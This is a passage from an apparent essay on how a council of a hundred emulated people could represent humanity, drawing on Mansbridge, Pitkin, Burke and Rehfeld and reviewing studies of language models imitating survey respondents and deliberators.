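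Young still thought that groups matter. People in similar social positions tend to share a perspective. They notice similar things and start from similar questions, but they can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two of the hundred come from an island nation that has lost half its land to the sea. One wants humanity to take no irreversible step for a thousand years, because she has seen what haste did to her home. The other wants people to settle as many planets as possible, so that no single disaster can destroy a nation again. They disagree about almost everything the hundred have to decide. But when anyone proposes a grand plan, both first ask who lives in the way of it, a question the others might not ask without them.

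Thinking in terms of perspectives removes most of the need for essentialism. Jane Mansbridge's reply to her critics, *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited* (2023), gives the example of legislators who smoke, who may be more opposed than others to cigarette taxes. They represent smokers descriptively without thinking of themselves as doing so. Nobody believes that smokers share an inner nature, but smoking makes certain views and knowledge more likely, and that is enough for this kind of representation.

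It also limits what a seat can do when the hundred vote. If organizers weighted votes by population, they might count the only islander's vote for more because several million people share her background. But her background is much better evidence of what those people would notice than of how they would vote. Weighting her vote treats them as unanimous, so the voting rule would be essentialist even if every deliberator rejected essentialism.

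Choosing members who will represent their group well is awkward for a different reason. Dovi and Wolbrecht (2023), in *Reevaluating the Contingent “Yes”*, describe a dilemma for people who study women in politics. Judging women in office by whether they act for women holds them to a standard that men escape, but not judging them this way undercuts the argument that the presence of women matters. Admitting that some women represent women poorly can also sound like a case for electing more men. Dovi and Wolbrecht think Mansbridge's approach avoids this, because the need for more women remains even if one woman fails to do what people hoped for. That is a good answer in a parliament, where a party can nominate someone else at the next election. The hundred will have no next election, so it matters far more which member is seated.

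The best available representative of a group may sometimes be an outsider. Salkin's summary of her book lists five contexts in which there are strong, though not always decisive, reasons to accept one. Two of these closely fit the case of the hundred: when members have no access to the place where the discussion happens, and when they explicitly ask an outsider to speak for them. A religious community that forbids brain scanning would have access only through the few untypical members who would break the rule. It might do better to nominate a doctor who has worked there for thirty years and has no objection to the procedure. Anyone who holds that only members can represent a group would have to reject the doctor, even if every member wanted her.

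### Three questions about a group's history

Mansbridge answers the charge of essentialism by basing the case for reserved seats on what has happened to a group rather than on any nature its members share. In her view, a group is a good candidate for reserved seats if something in the selection process gives it fewer places than chance would, its members consider themselves able to represent themselves adequately, and there is evidence that dominant groups have ever intentionally made it difficult or illegal for them to do so.

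Indigenous peoples make a good test, because they live on every inhabited continent and number very roughly 480 million, about 6% of humanity. Scanning would probably reduce their share of the hundred. Museums and universities collected the remains of Indigenous people for generations, often without consent, so many would have reason to refuse a procedure that involves slicing up their brains after death. The answer to the question about intentional exclusion is clearly yes, since Australia and Canada, for example, both kept many Indigenous people from voting in national elections until the early 1960s.

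It is hard to say whether Indigenous people think they can represent themselves. Leaders such as Rigoberta Menchú, who spoke to Guatemala's government on behalf of Indigenous communities, plainly thought so. But a Sámi reindeer herder in Norway may be sure that Sámi can represent Sámi, and have no opinion on whether a K'iche' speaker from Guatemala could represent them. Asking this assumes that Indigenous people worldwide form a single group, which a critic of essentialism would dispute.

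Still, Indigenous peoples pass the screening questions, and this doesn't require claiming that they share a nature. Many of them share a history in which others took their land and shut them out of government. Giving them a seat for that reason doesn't assume anything about its holder's opinions. However, the six or so seats that match their numbers would have to cover thousands of peoples, and the screening questions don't help choose among them.

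The questions also work less well for the hundred than for a legislature, because they are about past exclusion. That is a fair guide to who will go unheard in next year's budget debate. But the hundred might decide whether people should live for thousands of years, and the group with most to lose could be people who want to grow old and die as people do now. No law has ever kept them from voting, so they would fail the screening. Mansbridge also intends reserved seats to be temporary, phased out once reform has removed the barriers, but the hundred would sit only once and so couldn't phase them out.

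Some groups exist mainly because outsiders invented them. Salkin discusses people who "look Muslim", a category that includes many non-Muslims and that matters because of prejudice and discriminatory security policies. Its members may share nothing except the wish that others would stop classifying them this way. They might well qualify for a reserved seat under a test based on past mistreatment, but giving them one would make the classification official. Someone among the hundred could speak for them, but mainly to argue that they are not a group.

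Governments have not closely followed theorists' criteria for which groups should get quotas. *Electoral quotas and group representation* (2020), a survey of quotas around the world, notes that the groups that receive them vary a great deal, despite the principles that Mansbridge and others have set out. Organizers choosing groups for the hundred would face the same political pressures as governments, with more at stake.

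### How the argument changed by 2023

Mansbridge had returned to the problem of essentialism before the symposium, in *Quota Problems* (2005). She wrote that no existing country could achieve significant representation of women without some form of quota, and that quotas would inevitably increase essentialist beliefs. She advised governments to adopt quotas in their most flexible form and to campaign at the same time to explain the reasons for them without appealing to women's nature. The organizers of the hundred could follow her advice about explanation, but flexibility is harder because they fill each seat once and cannot adjust the numbers afterwards.

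In 2023 the journal *Politics & Gender* published a symposium on the 1999 article, with a reply from Mansbridge. The most serious criticism for this report's question came in *Exclusion by Design*, where Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo ask what happens to the case for descriptive representation when the people in charge do not want marginalized groups' interests represented. They call this bad faith exclusion. They are referring to leading Republicans in the United States, and mention a photograph of Vice President Mike Pence and members of the House Freedom Caucus discussing the removal of maternity coverage from a health law with no women in the room.

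Mansbridge accepts that she put too little stress on situations in which only power can counter power, though she denies ever expecting dominant groups to act in good faith without outside incentives. Under her original method, someone examines the circumstances and decides whether a group needs seats. If that person wants to keep the group out, they can find plenty of respectable reasons to refuse. Whoever controls the computers that run the hundred would be in that position, and could cite the dangers of essentialism as a reason to reserve no seats for anyone.

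Lara Greaves and Jennifer Curtin, who write about New Zealand, object to the word "contingent". They argue that a people with a treaty right to its own representatives should always have them. Mansbridge agrees, as long as the treaty does not violate human rights, and says that where there is deep historical injustice her four contexts are "close to irrelevant". This is a large concession, but it doesn't depend on essentialism, because the people's claim to its own representatives comes from an agreement and its breach. She adds that there would be strong reasons for concern if a dominant group said only people of its own "blood" could represent it.

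It is unclear how a treaty claim would carry over to the hundred. New Zealand's founding treaty is between Māori and the British Crown, and a worldwide council would not be a party to it. If the organizers honored every such treaty, peoples with treaties could fill many of the seats, while peoples whose conquerors never signed one would get none this way. It might be fairer to respect these claims by letting such peoples choose their own candidates for whatever seats they receive.

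Other contributors describe groups in more detail. Christina Xydias asks which shared experiences matter, and for which issues. Nadia Brown and three colleagues studied 10,073 Twitter messages and interviewed members of Congress. They show how Black women in Congress worked within both the Black caucus and the women's caucus but also needed spaces of their own, such as the Black Maternal Health Caucus. Mansbridge values these smaller meetings, where people with similar experiences can clarify their ideas before they face a skeptical audience. Among the hundred, a Black woman from Brazil might find a few others to meet with in this way, but the only member of a small ethnic group would have no one from that group to meet with.

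Magda Hinojosa and Kendall Funk add that representatives can make a group identity more or less noticeable through dress, hairstyle or the phrases they use. An emulated person has much more freedom to do this, because the simulated body is a design choice. If all hundred appeared to one another in plain, similar bodies, they would lose the visible markers that encourage people to treat differences produced by history as biological. But people outside would then find it harder to recognize any of the hundred as one of their own, and that recognition does much to make a group feel present. The deliberators could perhaps use plain bodies among themselves and familiar ones in public reports.

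Mansbridge has become more favorable to quotas since 1999, at least outside the United States. She cites Ana Catalano Weeks's finding that in wealthy democracies people can come to see legal quotas for women as natural, and that these quotas have some of their greatest effects on issues that parties had avoided, such as parental leave. She thinks extending legal quotas to other disadvantaged groups would be very hard politically. She still considers her four contexts relevant in most cases, but the symposium left her less confident that anyone can judge the need for group seats from general principles alone.

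### What a lottery leaves unsolved

A pure lottery avoids much of this because nobody has to name any groups. The organizers draw a hundred names from all of humanity and make no claim about what those people share with anyone else. A hostile official has no list of groups to manipulate, and outsiders can check the draw. A lottery also protects people whom a reserved seat would endanger, which is another of the contexts on Salkin's list. In a country that punishes people for leaving their religion, nobody could safely apply for a seat reserved for those who have left. A lottery could select such a person without anyone knowing they had left.

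A stratified lottery falls between a pure lottery and reserved seats. The organizers divide the population into categories, such as age bands and regions, and draw a fixed number of names from each. They name groups to make the sample more accurate, and nobody has to claim that a 70-year-old speaks for the old. The charge of essentialism applies only if people start to treat the categories as constituencies, which they may well do, especially if the organizers publish the list of categories.

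Even a pure lottery cannot control how the deliberators see one another. Suppose the draw includes one Quechua speaker. No one has appointed her to speak for the others, but when a question about Quechua speakers comes up, the other 99 deliberators will turn to her. The fewer seats a group wins, the more uniform the group will look. The table shows how often all of a group's seated members would take the same side of a question that divides the group as a whole.

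| Members among the hundred | All agree, though the group splits 50–50 | All agree, though the group splits 80–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 68% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% |
| 6 | 3% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% |

A group with only one representative always looks unanimous. If the group splits 80–20 on a question, a randomly drawn representative will belong to the minority one time in five, and the other groups' representatives will mistake the minority's view for the group's. Three representatives of an evenly divided group would all agree in a quarter of draws. False unanimity on evenly divided questions becomes rare only with about six representatives, which a group would need nearly half a billion people to have. Even then, a minority of one-fifth would often have no representative.

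The deliberators could allow for this. They would know how few people represented each group, and could treat each person as one witness. The organizers could also give them surveys, histories and recorded interviews, so that when the Quechua speaker described her people's view of land, the others could check how many Quechua speakers had said the same. This would be easy and would help a good deal with questions that someone had already asked. But in the seventieth year, the hundred may be discussing something that no survey covered, and she would then be their only source on what Quechua speakers think.

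### A century without a successor

A legislature's impression of a group changes as its membership changes. A seat with four-year terms comes up for election 25 times in a century. If one member gives a misleading impression of Black voters or farmers, the next may correct it, and the contrast between the two shows that people in the group differ. The hundred emulated people would have the same members throughout the century. Whatever the others concluded about Quechua speakers from the only one among them, no new member would arrive to change their minds.

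Meanwhile, the woman they know becomes less like the people she represents, for whom only a few weeks pass. Her companions may mistake the changes in her for new insight into her people, and so may she. In an ordinary parliament, she would discover the mistake on her next visit home.

Copying her to give her people more votes would make the problem worse. The emulated Quechua speakers would then be much alike, as essentialism assumes, but they would be representing people who differ from one another.

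Emulation offers one remedy that parliaments lack. The organizers could scan more people than they need and keep the extra ones paused. In the fiftieth year, they could start a second Quechua speaker, whose memories of home would still feel recent, and ask her whether the first one's account of their people sounds right. If the two disagreed, the other deliberators would at least learn that the group is not all alike. But the newcomer might not dare to contradict companions who had fifty years of shared habits. She would also need to have agreed beforehand to wake among strangers fifty years later. This check would be impossible for any group in which only one person had accepted scanning.

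## What do language-model imitations of real people show about likeness?

The organizers of the hundred would need to know how much one nurse reveals about other nurses, and whether people who agree today would still agree after a century of thought. No emulated people exist to test this on. The nearest experiments use large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers describe a person to the model, tell it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with those of real people. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, these imitations are simulations at best, because they copy what people say but not the brains that produce it.

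The description given to the language model may be only a group label, or it may be a two-hour interview with one person. Most experiments test whether the imitation matches people's present answers. A few test whether its answers change in the same way as people's after hearing arguments, which is closer to what 8 billion people would need from the hundred representing them.

### Answering as a member of a group

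In mid-2023, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson told four language models to speak as members of 16 American groups, such as women, Black men and people with impaired vision. They also recruited 3,200 people, some of whom answered for their own group while others imitated a group they did not belong to. Their paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), reports that the models often sounded more like the outsiders than like the group's own members. One model, asked for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, mentioned being unable to see the border. When the question was what life is like for the group in America today, the models were closer to the outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures of similarity) for people with impaired vision and in 23 of 24 for white people.

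Wang and colleagues trace this to the models' training text, which rarely states who wrote it. When a text does name a group, the writer often doesn't belong to it. White Americans, for example, seldom mention their own race, so much of the writing about being white comes from people who aren't. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely words, which makes its answers less varied. In a hundred answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible ratings. When GPT-4's output was made more random, it turned into gibberish before it became as varied as the human answers.

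Newer models have the same problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as 640 invented Koreans, each with a life story, and compared the results with national surveys. Within demographic groups, the simulated share choosing a given side differed from the real share by 29 percentage points on average. On one question about the low birth rate, nearly all the invented Koreans took the same side, while real Koreans split 61 to 39. Two invented people of the same sex, age band, education and region chose the same pair of options nearly half the time, compared with 4 to 8% of the time for two real people.

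When the surveys showed one group favoring a position more than another did, the imitations got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. They were therefore not simply exaggerating real differences between groups, as a model that stereotypes might. The life stories did not reduce the average error, which was 31 points with them and 30 without. This is not surprising, because the stories described no particular person.

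### Answering as a particular person

Detail about a real person can make a model's imitation of them much more accurate. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions, and the participants then answered surveys. In the 2026 revision of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 read differing amounts about each participant and predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers kept the answers it had to predict out of the material it read.

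With only demographic facts, the model picked the participant's answer 60.4% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% from giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview and the other survey answers, it reached 72.8%. Participants repeated only 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later, so the personal detail closed about two-thirds of the gap between the model's demographic-only accuracy and the participants' own consistency.

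Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. Random guessing scores 0.629. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too.

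| What the imitation is based on | Park and colleagues: answers matched | Peng and colleagues: accuracy | Peng and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal facts | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.20 |

In Peng and colleagues' studies, imitations built from 500 of a person's answers were more accurate than those built from demographic facts, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. These detailed twins were somewhat better at ranking people, though. If one woman rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7 and a similar woman rates hers at 4, demographic imitations might give 3 for both, while detailed twins might give 3 and 5. The detailed twins get the order right, but each answer is still off by a point. The twins' answers also varied less than the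 people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

The two studies used different models and measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests, their detailed imitations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic imitation 64% of the time, so better models or better data can reverse that distortion. (Park and two coauthors later founded a company that develops such simulations.) A third study, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), found that the spread of imitated answers about retirement was on average 29% closer to the real spread when the model was given about 175 survey answers per person than when it was given seven demographic facts.

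The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Park's interviews covered family, work and politics, and so does the General Social Survey. The researchers estimated that the interviews contained direct answers to about a tenth of the questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four-tenths. Peng's twins had to respond to unfamiliar tasks, such as judging hiring algorithms, using data mostly from personality and reasoning tests. Predicting what a person would think about the far future would likewise mean inferring answers to unfamiliar questions from data on other subjects.

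More detail also didn't improve predictions when participants had to act on their values. Park's participants played games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Imitations based on full interviews predicted these choices no better than imitations based on demographics, or than assuming that everyone made the average choice. The interviews recorded what people said about themselves, which may be a poor guide to how they treat others when they have something to lose. A brain scan would not have this limitation, because it would capture whatever produces the behavior, including what the person would never mention.

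### Standing in for someone in a group decision

A representative has to take part in a decision as well as answer questions. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this, using records of 2,290 people in Britain. In groups of three to five, the participants had written opinions on a political question. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticized it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained other models to write the criticisms on the participants' behalf.

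One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that the rich would leave if it were too severe. When imitating this person, the smaller trained model generated only a statement of agreement with the draft, while the larger one also generated the caveat that the tax should not drive people out of the country.

Jarrett and colleagues do not require a stand-in to use the same words as the original. They judge it by the outcome. Let π* be the way the real people behave, π̃ the way their stand-ins behave, τ the decision procedure, ω the final decision, and Q the value of that decision to each person. The measure is

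max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

where E is the expected value and L is the size of the difference. A perfect stand-in scores zero: whichever of the procedures under consideration the group uses, people can expect to do as well as if they had come themselves. This resembles Pitkin's substantive view more than her descriptive one, since a stand-in could be nothing like the original and still pass.

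The trained models did well by this standard. Replacing one participant's criticism, or everyone's, lowered the value of the final statement little or not at all. But another model estimated that value, and the participants never saw the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues also noticed that the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. A bad stand-in for a lone dissenter therefore passes the test, because the group would have ignored the dissenter anyway. An outcome test would reveal a bad stand-in for the only Quechua speaker among the hundred only if the other 99 were already listening to her.

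The measure also assumes that people's wants stay fixed while they decide. That is reasonable for an hour's discussion of a tax, but a century of reflection is meant to change them. We cannot use Jarrett and colleagues' formula to decide whether to judge the hundred by people's present values or by the values they would reach after reflection. The researchers also intend their stand-ins for simulation, not as substitutes for accountable people.

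### Changing one's mind as a person would

An imitation that matches someone's present answers may still change its answers in the wrong direction. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested this with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters read balanced briefings and discussed policy. Five models, each imitating the voters, answered the same questions before and after reading balanced briefings. On five statements about supporters of the other party, the voters became 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's imitations became 0.50 points more hostile, although their starting opinions had been plausible. Hostility fell five to seven times as much as the voters' in the imitations by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, and hardly changed in DeepSeek V3's.

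The comparison is not entirely fair. The voters met one another, which may be what made them less hostile, while the imitations only read. The imitations were also based on 13 demographic facts, so they lacked the personal detail that helped in Park's study. But neither point explains why the GPT-5.1 and Gemini imitations both became 0.75 points less hostile when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Those shifts were more than three times as large as the voters' and had nothing to do with political arguments.

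Jang and colleagues put their invented Koreans in groups of six, split evenly between two positions, for three rounds of debate. The exchanges looked like real deliberation: participants replied to one another respectfully, gave reasons for both sides, and 35 to 50% of them switched position. The researchers then reran the debates without letting participants see what the others wrote. In five of the six models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place, so most of the apparent persuasion did not depend on reading anyone else's arguments. On most questions, groups that began unanimously on one side also finished close to groups that began unanimously on the other. Their common endpoint usually differed from the real population's view and lay on the side of the model's initial bias.

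Jang and colleagues also tested imitations based on individual people's records. They used a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, in which the organizers surveyed participants several times. The imitations, built from 498 respondents' first survey records, reproduced neither the initial spread of opinion nor the way opinion later shifted.

Both tests cover only the changes of opinion around a single deliberative poll. No one has recorded where a century of reflection leads anybody, so researchers cannot train a model to predict this or check its predictions. A faithful emulation would avoid this problem for the person scanned, who would do the reflecting. But the hundred's conclusions would still be a prediction of what the 8 billion would conclude, and that prediction assumes that people who start out alike change in the same way.

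### What carries over to emulated people

Much of the sameness in these experiments is a defect of language models. The twins all share one model, and their answers drift toward that model's own. A hundred emulated people would each have a different brain, and an emulated nurse would keep whatever opinions set her apart from other nurses. The quality of her emulation also wouldn't depend on how much people like her had written. That matters because, as Wang and colleagues note, 37% of the world's population has never used the internet.

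So flat imitations are no evidence that emulated representatives would be flat. The human answers better support the essentialism objection. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on some participants' real answers and tested it on other participants. It scored 62.2% with demographic facts alone and 75.2% with interviews and surveys. Its training data included how real groups answer the test questions, so internet stereotypes can hardly explain its low score with demographic facts. Those facts reveal little about how any one person will answer.

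Groups can differ even when knowing someone's group doesn't improve a guess about their answer. If 60% of nurses and 80% of farmers favor a proposal, the best guess for anyone in either job is "in favor". A large sample of each would show the difference, but one nurse and one farmer probably would not. This is a stronger argument against treating a lone deliberator's vote as her group's vote than against including her for what she might notice, which multiple-choice surveys don't measure. In response to Wang's open-ended questions, models speaking as non-binary people usually described the hardship of having their pronouns ignored. Actual non-binary participants raised things the models missed, such as using more than one set of pronouns and disputes over who counts as non-binary.

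The organizers could use some, but not all, of these tests. Park's best benchmark was the participant's own answers two weeks later. An emulated person would be scanned after death, so the organizers could not retest the original and could compare the emulation only with answers she had recorded while alive. Even a perfect match would cover only the opinions she held at the time.

To learn anything about how opinions change, the organizers could ask a random sample of living people to discuss some of the same questions for a weekend. They could then compare the changes in that group's opinions with the changes in the hundred's opinions over their own first weekend, which would take about three minutes of outside time. If the two groups moved in opposite directions, the organizers would have good reason to stop. If they moved in the same direction, that would still be weak evidence about the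 hundred's opinions in the seventieth year.

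## Could the deliberators use their own judgment on everyone's behalf?

By the seventieth year, the hundred emulated people would probably not resemble the living closely enough for likeness to justify their decisions. They could instead serve as trustees, who use their own judgment on behalf of the people they represent, unlike delegates, who do what those people ask. Trustees don't need to resemble anyone, so the organizers could choose a hundred people for their good judgment without asking how a living nurse would react.

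### Burke and the voters of Bristol

The best-known defense of trustee representation is Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774. According to an editor's note to the speech, the patron who controlled Burke's previous seat could no longer afford to nominate him, and two Bristol merchants put his name forward after voting had begun. The city's other new member, Henry Cruger, came from the same party, according to Bristol Ideas (2022), a local cultural organization. Burke understood Cruger to have just told the voters that their instructions should bind their members of Parliament.

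Burke thought a representative should keep in close touch with voters, give their wishes great weight and always put their interest before his own, but should not give up his judgment to them. He said the voters' will ought to prevail if government were only a matter of will, but he thought it was a matter of reason. He objected that instructions from voters settle a question before the discussion has begun, and leave the decision to people who may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

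The argument from distance applies even more strongly to the hundred. A Bristol merchant could read about a debate in Parliament within days. In the sixtieth year of the deliberation, only about three weeks would have passed outside, and people sending instructions from there would have missed sixty years of argument.

There is also a case for delegates, who only carry out the instructions of the people they represent. Those people have to live with the result and know things about their own lives that nobody in a distant assembly does, and a person's confidence in their own judgment is poor evidence that it is good. But delegates would have little use for a century of deliberation, because most people have no opinion yet on the questions the assembly would consider.

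Burke also argued that a representative should serve the good of the whole nation. He saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests, so if Bristol wanted something that would harm the rest of the country, Bristol's own member should oppose it. By the same reasoning, an emulated islander should vote against her island if helping it would leave humanity as a whole worse off. This claim is separate from the one about judgment, since a person can think independently and still care only about one island.

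### What Pitkin kept from both sides

Hanna Pitkin called the dispute between trustees and delegates the mandate-independence controversy and described several positions between the two extremes. A representative might consult constituents before doing anything new, and then obey them or resign. Another might do what constituents would probably want until they send instructions. A third might follow their own judgment except where they have made promises. Promises would suit the hundred best, because constant consultation would halt a fast program. Before the scan, each candidate could publish a short list of things they would never endorse, such as torture. A longer list would leave them less to reflect on.

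Pitkin also denied that a representative should do whatever the represented person would have done. She imagined standing in at a financial conference for a man named Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would have panicked and made the wrong choice, but his representative has no duty to do the same. An accurate emulation of Jones would panic too, so accuracy alone doesn't make an emulated person a good representative, even of the person scanned. The representative then has to choose between following Jones's wishes and looking after his welfare.

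Pitkin thought both sides were right about what "represent" means. A representative who only relays orders isn't acting, and people whose representative ignores them aren't acting through anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her solution is that the representative may act independently in people's interest but must treat them as capable of action and judgment. Their wishes need not cause each decision, but must be able to make a difference. There must also be no serious, lasting conflict between the representative and the people represented, and a representative who goes against their wishes must have a good reason based on their own interest.

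Sealing the hundred's computer would prevent living people from influencing the deliberation for five weeks, which is shorter than many parliaments' summer breaks. What happens when the computer opens matters much more. If the verdict is a proposal, people can object, and Pitkin's conditions might still hold. If an institution carries it out immediately and irreversibly, people's wishes can't affect the outcome.

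Pitkin's conditions set only outer limits. She thought that where people stand within those limits depends on their wider view of politics, including what they think political questions are like and how they compare the abilities of rulers and ruled. Most people would let an engineer decide how thick a dam should be, but not which religion they follow. Deciding on long-term values raises both kinds of question. It seems that careful people could find out whether a digital mind can suffer, but nobody seems to be an expert on how much excitement is worth giving up for safety.

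### Eight kinds of representative

In *Representation Rethought* (2009), the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued that "trustee" and "delegate" each bundle together three separate choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes them, they are:

- Aims: does the representative seek the good of all, or of a part?
- Source of judgment: does the representative rely on their own judgment, or on someone else's?
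- Responsiveness: how far do sanctions, usually the prospect of losing an election, affect what the representative does?

Burke's trustee seeks the good of all, relies on his own judgment and takes little notice of sanctions. A delegate is usually pictured as the opposite in all three respects. But each of the three can vary separately, which gives eight types. The table lists Rehfeld's name for each type and a design for emulated deliberators that would fit it.

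| Good of | Judgment | Response to sanctions | Rehfeld's name | A design that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Own | Weak | Burkean trustee | The hundred deliberate in a sealed computer and give one final verdict |
| All | Another's | Weak | Civil servant | They apply a moral charter written by others, and nobody can remove them |
| All | Own | Strong | Madisonian lawmaker | They think for themselves, but a world assembly can replace them after each report |
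| All | Another's | Strong | Anti-Federalist | They follow polls on what would be best for humanity, and lose their seats if they depart from them |
| Part | Own | Weak | Volunteer | An islander takes up the cause of low-lying nations, and nobody can remove her |
| Part | Another's | Weak | Ambassador | A government's envoy carries fixed instructions into a sealed computer |
| Part | Own | Strong | Professional | A religious community hires an emulated lawyer, whom it can dismiss |
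| Part | Another's | Strong | Pared-down delegate | A deliberator casts votes as one country directs, and that country can switch her off |

Other writers use some of these names differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia names Madison as the thinker most strongly associated with the delegate position, while Rehfeld's Madisonian lawmaker uses independent judgment and differs from Burke's trustee only in worrying about the next election. "Responsiveness" also has a narrow meaning here. A deliberator who reads every letter from outside and changes her mind because of one still counts as weakly responsive if the threat of removal wouldn't move her.

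The hundred are Burkean trustees only if they aim at everyone's good, and nothing about their position ensures that they do. The same is true of the single deliberator in Christiano's scheme, who answers to nobody. Whether that person acts as a trustee for humanity or as a volunteer for a favorite cause depends entirely on what they care about. Organizers can write a charter, and they can make sanctions matter by slowing the program down and keeping replacements ready, but they can't make deliberators aim at everyone's good by requiring it.

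Rehfeld also discusses an instructed trustee, whose constituents order her to use independent judgment. She is hard to classify under the old labels because she can obey her constituents only by not deferring to them. Separating the choices mostly removes this difficulty, since her constituents decide how she is to make decisions and she decides everything else.

This may be the most attractive of these designs for the hundred. Suppose 70% of voters in a worldwide referendum tell them to work out humanity's values for themselves. Most voters would then have asked for the deliberators' independence. Burke's voters never asked for his, since he explained his views on instructions only after the poll had closed. Still, it is hard for voters to give such an order with full knowledge, because nobody can foresee where a century of thought will lead, and the other 30% would not have given it at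 all. If the majority withdrew the order after reading an interim report, deliberators who carried on would be ordinary Burkean trustees again.

### Choosing people instead of watching them

Jane Mansbridge objects to the word "trustee" for a different reason: it suggests that some people are wiser than others and that only the wiser ones should rule. Burke did think something like this, but a representative can act independently without being anyone's superior. *Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge 2003) calls such representatives gyroscopic, after the spinning device that keeps its own direction. Voters choose a representative for the direction that person is already going in, and often look for a candidate who seems just like them.

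Mansbridge (2005) explains in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* that voters in this arrangement change what the legislature does by putting the representative in it, not by changing what that person does. She compares this to a horse race, where it is better to pick a horse that wants to run than to rely on the whip.

This relies on what Mansbridge calls the selection model, which has two conditions. The representative must already want, for their own reasons, to act roughly as the represented wish. The represented must also have good information about those reasons, or about past behavior that reveals them. If both conditions hold, people do better to put their effort into choosing representatives well than into monitoring and punishing them. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, adds that the model is efficient when representatives are hard to monitor,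 face decisions that nobody can predict and have to act flexibly, all of which is true of the hundred.

She also thinks that close control can spoil good motives. In one experiment she cites, people solved puzzles in three sessions, and the experimenter paid one group for each puzzle they solved in the second. In the third session, with the experimenter out of the room, that group did fewer puzzles than the others. Perhaps a deliberator who fears deletion would start protecting her position instead of thinking about the question. This worry is reasonable, though a puzzle experiment is weak evidence about a century of moral thought.

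Emulation could give the organizers better information than any voter has ever had. They could run a copy of each candidate for ten simulated years, which would take under four days, and see how she treats a lone dissenter or reacts to being wrong. (The copies would presumably be people too, and someone would have to decide what became of them.)

Even so, the selection model fits the hundred less well than it first appears to. A voter who wants lower taxes can look for a candidate who wants the same, but the organizers can't choose people for their conclusions about humanity's values without deciding the matter in advance. They can choose only for character, such as honesty, patience and concern for strangers, and character can change. Suppose, for illustration, that each deliberator has a 1% chance per year of losing the concern for strangers that got her the seat. A senator at the same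 risk would have a 94% chance of keeping it through a six-year term. After a century, only about 37 of the hundred deliberators would still have it. Even at a tenth of that rate, nine or ten would have lost it. Selection therefore has to work far better for a hundred-year term than for a six-year one.

Mansbridge's answer to this problem in ordinary politics is that gyroscopic representation requires good public discussion when people choose a representative, and an easy way to keep or remove that person afterwards. She thinks the relationship should rest mainly on selection, with some use of sanctions. She also warns that very capable representatives can encourage everyone else to leave everything to them. Humanity wouldn't lose the habit of moral thought in five weeks, but people would have much less reason to keep it up afterwards if the verdict settled humanity's values for good.

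In *Clarifying the Concept of Representation* (2011), a reply to Rehfeld, Mansbridge proposes replacing the trustee concept with the selection model. Her term "gyroscopic" describes representatives who rely mostly on their own judgment and respond little to sanctions, which covers both the Burkean trustee and the volunteer in Rehfeld's scheme. She leaves open whose good they serve. She also wants theorists to look beyond the characteristics of individual representatives to their relationship with constituents and the whole system around them. In *The Concepts of Representation* (2011), Rehfeld answers that he and Mansbridge disagree mainly about concepts, and that failing to find real examples of a type is not in itself a reason to discard it.

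For emulated deliberators, both have a point. No such council exists, so a scheme limited to observed cases would leave it out. But Rehfeld's three choices do not account for how much authority the council has. The same hundred people, with the same aims and independence, would be alarming as the final authority, even if they would be harmless as one advisory body among several.

### Trusting minds that know more

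The case for trustees depends on their knowing better than the people they represent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what it would mean to defer to people who scanned their brains and gradually enlarged the resulting minds until each filled a fifty-floor building of computers. In his thought experiment, perhaps ten million of these minds spend about a thousand years trying to understand everything humans have ever tried to understand.

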